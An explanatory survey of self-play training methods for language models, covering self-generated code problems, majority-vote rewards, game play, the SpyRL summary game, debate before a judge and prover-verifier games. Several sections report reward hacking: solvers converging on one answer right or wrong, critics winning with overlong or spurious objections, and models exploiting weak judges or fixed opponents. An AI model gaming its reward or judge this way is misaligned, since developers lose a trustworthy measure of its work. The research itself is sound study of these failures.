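The rules of chess determine the result of a game between two copies of AlphaZero, but no rule can pick the better of two summaries when two copies of a language model summarise the same report. To get around this, researchers have tried having a model set itself problems whose answers a program can compute, rewarding a model for agreeing with itself, and turning the task into a contest with a winner. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play research on language models and found it concentrated in fields such as mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers.

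### Problems that a program can answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both write problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it. If the program squares a number and the output is 9, both 3 and −3 are correct.
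- In induction, it sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that must also give the right outputs for the other half.

Python, rather than the problem-setting model, computes the output, so the model can set a confusing problem but can't attach a wrong answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use potentially harmful packages or give different outputs when run twice.

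The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the problem-setter earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the problem-setter receives a reward of 0.75. It receives nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If problems that always defeat the solver were rewarded, the problem-setter could get the maximum reward by setting impossible ones.

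Predicting the output of invented programs has little use in itself, so the value of this training depends on whether it improves performance on other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on three programming tests rose from 56.6% to 61.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the training included no human-written mathematics problems. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 selected problems. Larger versions gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, while Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points.

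These models had already learned from much human-written text and code, and self-play may mostly have made that knowledge easier to use. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, compared models trained by this method with their starting models. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the starting models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments covered only two model sizes.

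Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that such training can't produce a solution to which the starting model gives no probability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so in practice the limit is that training can't reinforce a solution so rare that the model never generates it. AlphaZero can get past this limit because its search regularly finds better moves than its network would choose, but Absolute Zero has no equivalent.

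### Agreement as a reward

If no program can compute the answer, a developer can have the model answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. This method doesn't need an answer key, human raters or a judge.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Suppose that a share *p* of the model's answers match the majority. With a KL coefficient of β, one update can raise that share to at most

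$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

If β is 1 and 40% of the answers match the majority answer at the start, the limit is 64% after one update, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority is right. If the majority answer stays the same, the model eventually gives it every time, which He and colleagues call sharpening.

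Sharpening can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its accuracy starts at 48%, and full sharpening would raise it to 70%. A developer could get the same 70% without training by taking a majority vote over many attempts, so training only lets a single attempt match the vote. If there were 30 questions of the first kind and 70 of the second, accuracy would start at 32% and fall to 30%. In both cases, agreement among the model's answers to each question would rise to 100%.

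He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, it matched or beat a copy trained on the correct answers in three competitions. Then accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. They tried five rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement, and varied four training settings. Performance eventually declined with nearly every combination, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. Some rewards led to very short answers, and others to answers padded with repetition.

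A separate experiment trained the model on one problem at a time, for 25 problems, and rewarded confidence instead of agreement. For only three problems, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct. For the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers suggest that a model can become certain about a few dozen answers without changing much else. Consistent with this, the KL divergence was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32. Stability on small sets makes agreement useful for adapting a model to a short test just before it takes it. When a model trained on a set of 40 competition problems, its accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady.

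Training on 32 problems where the majority vote was almost always wrong also improved accuracy on AIME 2024, though the model can't have learned correct answers from those votes. Other researchers also got gains from random rewards. An early improvement is therefore weak evidence that a reward contains useful information.

A model can improve by checking its own answers if checking is easy enough. He et al. used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression is hard, but confirming its value takes only simple arithmetic. When the model's own checks supplied the reward, the checks became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Zhou's model, which judged its own arithmetic answers in a harder setting, got better at passing its own checks but didn't get more answers right.

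### Filtering the problems

Agreement can also work for longer if something outside the model controls which problems it trains on. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in a loop much like Absolute Zero's, in which the model wrote Python programs and then predicted their output. They varied three parts of the loop:

- They rewarded the solver either for correct predictions or for agreement. Under agreement, an answer that matched *k* of the sixteen predictions, counting itself, earned *k*/16.
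- They paid the problem-setter 1 minus the solver's success rate. To measure success, they used either the program's real output or the output that the problem-setter had claimed.
- They switched a filter on or off. The filter admitted a problem only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, the loop admitted any response in a readable format.

The table shows accuracy at the end of training. The last column comes from a control experiment in a much simpler programming language.

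| Filter | Solver's reward | Output used to pay the problem-setter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correctness | Real | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Real | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Claimed | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Correctness | Real | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Correctness | Claimed | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Real | 0.2% | 38% |
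| Off | Agreement | Claimed | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed, even those that rewarded the solver for correct answers.

The runs that rewarded correctness failed because the problem-setter filled the training pool with programs whose output nobody could reliably predict. For instance, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time it runs. Pu and colleagues' formula for the problem-setter's reward, unlike Absolute Zero's, gives the maximum reward for a problem that the solver never gets right. Their conclusion that no reward can replace the filter therefore applies only to the rewards they tried.

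The runs that rewarded agreement failed because the solver could earn full marks by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. The control experiment helped separate this cause from the effect of unpredictable programs. It used a simple language with fifteen operations and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression in it has exactly one output, so the problem-setter can't write an ambiguous one. For example, if *x* is 3 and *y* is 4, MAX(ADD(*x*, *y*), MUL(*x*, *x*)) always gives 9. Without the filter, the runs that rewarded correctness stayed near their starting accuracy, while those that rewarded agreement still got worse. With only 150 test questions per run, differences of a few points mean little, but a fall from 53% to 18% is far too large to be chance.

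Pu and colleagues also found that, without the filter, agreement training on Python collapsed faster when the problem-setter's reward depended on real outputs. They call this the grounded proposer paradox. Their explanation is that a better-informed problem-setter writes clean, well-structured programs, and a solver can quickly settle on one answer to these, even a wrong one. This is plausible, but it does not fit well with their other claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems. In the simple language, the run with the better-informed problem-setter ended with higher accuracy, 38% against 18%, so the paradox may be specific to the Python task.

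They then let some faulty problems through the filter. When it admitted 5% of them, the solver's agreement rose well above its accuracy on the training problems, but test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted 20%, but only 0.4% when it admitted 40%, although an average over several kinds of test still looked normal. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that learning continues as long as a grader accepts good items more often than bad ones, which this filter still did. But that theory assumes a fixed set of problems. In self-play, faulty problems affect what the problem-setter writes next, so errors can build up.

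A strict filter doesn't keep the loop supplied with new problems. In the fully filtered run with claimed outputs and agreement rewards, fewer than 1% of the problem-setter's proposals eventually qualified for training. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of new problems of suitable difficulty. Showing the problem-setter outside examples might help. When Yu and colleagues asked models for 1,000 questions without examples, DeepSeek-V4's questions covered the equivalent of about 12 distinct kinds. With examples from an existing dataset, a problem-setter reached about 29.

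The filter also limits where this method can work. In the agreement runs, the solver received no feedback on whether its answers were right, but the Python interpreter still confirmed that each problem had a definite answer. The interpreter can't do this for a question about a legal dispute, which can't be run as code.

### Board and card games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models an exact win signal by having them play real games. Each model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The winning side earned 1 and the losing side −1. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers then tested it on eight sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions.

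| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

Winning at poker doesn't require algebra, so something more general must have carried over to mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest it was habits of reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the models' written reasoning and found that, late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

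The gains were largest in models that had received little training beyond predicting text. The last two models in the table, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained at most 2 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games. Both results suggest that much of the benefit came from learning to reason step by step towards a goal, which other kinds of training can also teach.

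Even so, the opponent mattered. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse. Against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than in self-play and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues think it had learned to exploit that opponent's habits. Throughout self-play training, the model won about half its games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. A developer therefore needs a separate test to tell whether the model is still improving, because the win rate doesn't show it.

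Playing both sides also caused a problem with the reward. If the player who moves first has an advantage, some of its wins come from that advantage rather than from good reasoning. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a separate running average of the results for each side of each game and subtracted it from the reward. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its general reasoning scores fell.

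### Finding the writer who missed something

Board games leave a large gap between the contest and the real task. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, tried to make the gap smaller by building the contest out of the task itself. Their method, SpyRL, is based on the party game *Who Is the Spy?* and has two stages:

1. Five copies of a model summarise a document. Four of them see all of it, and the fifth, the spy, sees a version with 20% of the text hidden.
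2. Every player reads the five summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.

The system chose the spy, so it can check exactly which votes are correct. A correct vote earns 1. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. If the spy gets *m* votes and the other four get an average of *m̄*, the spy earns −β(*m* − *m̄*), where β is a constant. The other four share what the spy loses, so the five writers' rewards add up to zero. Those with fewer votes get a larger share, and a second constant sets how much larger. Suppose the spy gets three votes, two others get one each, and both constants are 1. The spy earns −2.5, the two writers with one vote earn 0.125 each, and the two with none earn 1.125 each.

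Only the voters have an exact signal. The writers' reward depends on the opinions of other copies of the model, and the method's pseudocode describes it as "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". Avoiding suspicion is a proxy for writing well. It seems a reasonable one for summaries, because four of the five voters have the full document and can notice an omission. But if all five copies share a fault, such as a dull style, it won't make any of them look suspicious, just as KataGo's weakness did not make it lose games against itself.

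In 100 games of each kind, writers who received more votes tended to rank lower when GPT-4o judged quality. GPT-4o preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's summaries of government reports to the untrained model's in 74.6% of comparisons. For stories, ten doctoral students ranked answers to 400 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They placed the trained model above the untrained one 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. The students' rankings are better evidence than GPT-4o's judgments, but nobody ran a similar test with human readers for the summaries.

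Wang and colleagues also compared SpyRL with rubric training. SpyRL beat a model trained with Qwen3.5-27B as the grader and roughly tied with one trained with GPT-4o, whose grading cost about $900. The GPT-4o version was slightly better than SpyRL on coherence and consistency but slightly worse on emotion.

The voters had to keep learning. In a mathematics version, where players write and solve a problem based on a text, full training raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.2% to 79.5%. With the voters frozen, accuracy levelled off at about 72% because they could no longer tell which answers were better. Skill at one version of the game didn't always transfer to another. After the model trained on the mathematics version, its stories lost to the original model's in 59% of comparisons.

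### Debate before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate in front of a judge. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to refute, so a judge who couldn't find an error alone could recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. Every debate has a winner, but the judge chooses the winner based on which side was more persuasive.

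Debate can improve a judge's verdicts even if nobody trains the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve programming and logic problems and weaker models judge the answers. They compared judges that saw only a defence by the model that wrote the answer with judges that also saw a critic's arguments. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

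Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, since a model can learn to exploit a judge that accepts them. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked its criticisms. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Letting the two sides reply to each other produced no measurable improvement. The two conditions for the critic to help are still a hypothesis, since they are based on only five pairings.

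In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went on to train the debaters. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. One model played both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered a competition-style mathematics problem and Bob wrote a critique. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In these debates, the researchers used an answer key only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained the model without a critic, rewarding it by either the judge's votes or the answer key.

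| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, but the improvement was only 2 points. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising after accuracy peaked, while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters more than the 2-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The model exploited an even weaker judge sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made up for this.

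The game worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and longer, and Bob won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers limit the players in some way.

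The scoring causes this, because when Alice is right, Bob can raise his reward only by persuading the judge that she is wrong. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward still rose whenever the judge rejected one. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which Alice's counterpart became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

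Kenton and colleagues also tried using the answer key to train a critic to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent and hard to persuade. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that human judges may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. In that study, debaters had to defend an assigned statement for three rounds and could not concede, even if the statement was wrong.

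### Provers and verifiers

In a prover–verifier game, a prover model has to convince a verifier model that its solution is correct. The idea comes from computer science research on interactive proofs. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the two guarantees such a proof should offer. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim can convince the verifier. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim almost never can. If a false claim has at most a 50% chance of surviving each round of questions, whatever happened in earlier rounds, it has at most a 0.1% chance of surviving ten.

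With both guarantees, winning the game would be very good evidence of a correct solution, but a language-model verifier may provide neither. Near the limit of its knowledge, it may reject sound arguments or miss the flaws in bad ones, and more questions won't help if it lacks the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. *Trust but Verify* reports strong results in chemistry and physics, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover over many rounds.

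In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used such games to train models to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this training aims for reasoning that is easy to follow, which is different from reaching a true conclusion. The two aims can conflict, because a model that must keep its solutions simple may solve fewer problems. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

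*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the conflict by dividing the work between two models. A solver, which stays fixed during training, solves the problem, and a translator learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. In the experiments, this made solutions easier to follow without reducing accuracy, although the researchers had not yet measured the improvement with human readers. A faithful translator preserves the solver's mistakes, so the method helps a verifier find errors but doesn't teach the solver to avoid them.
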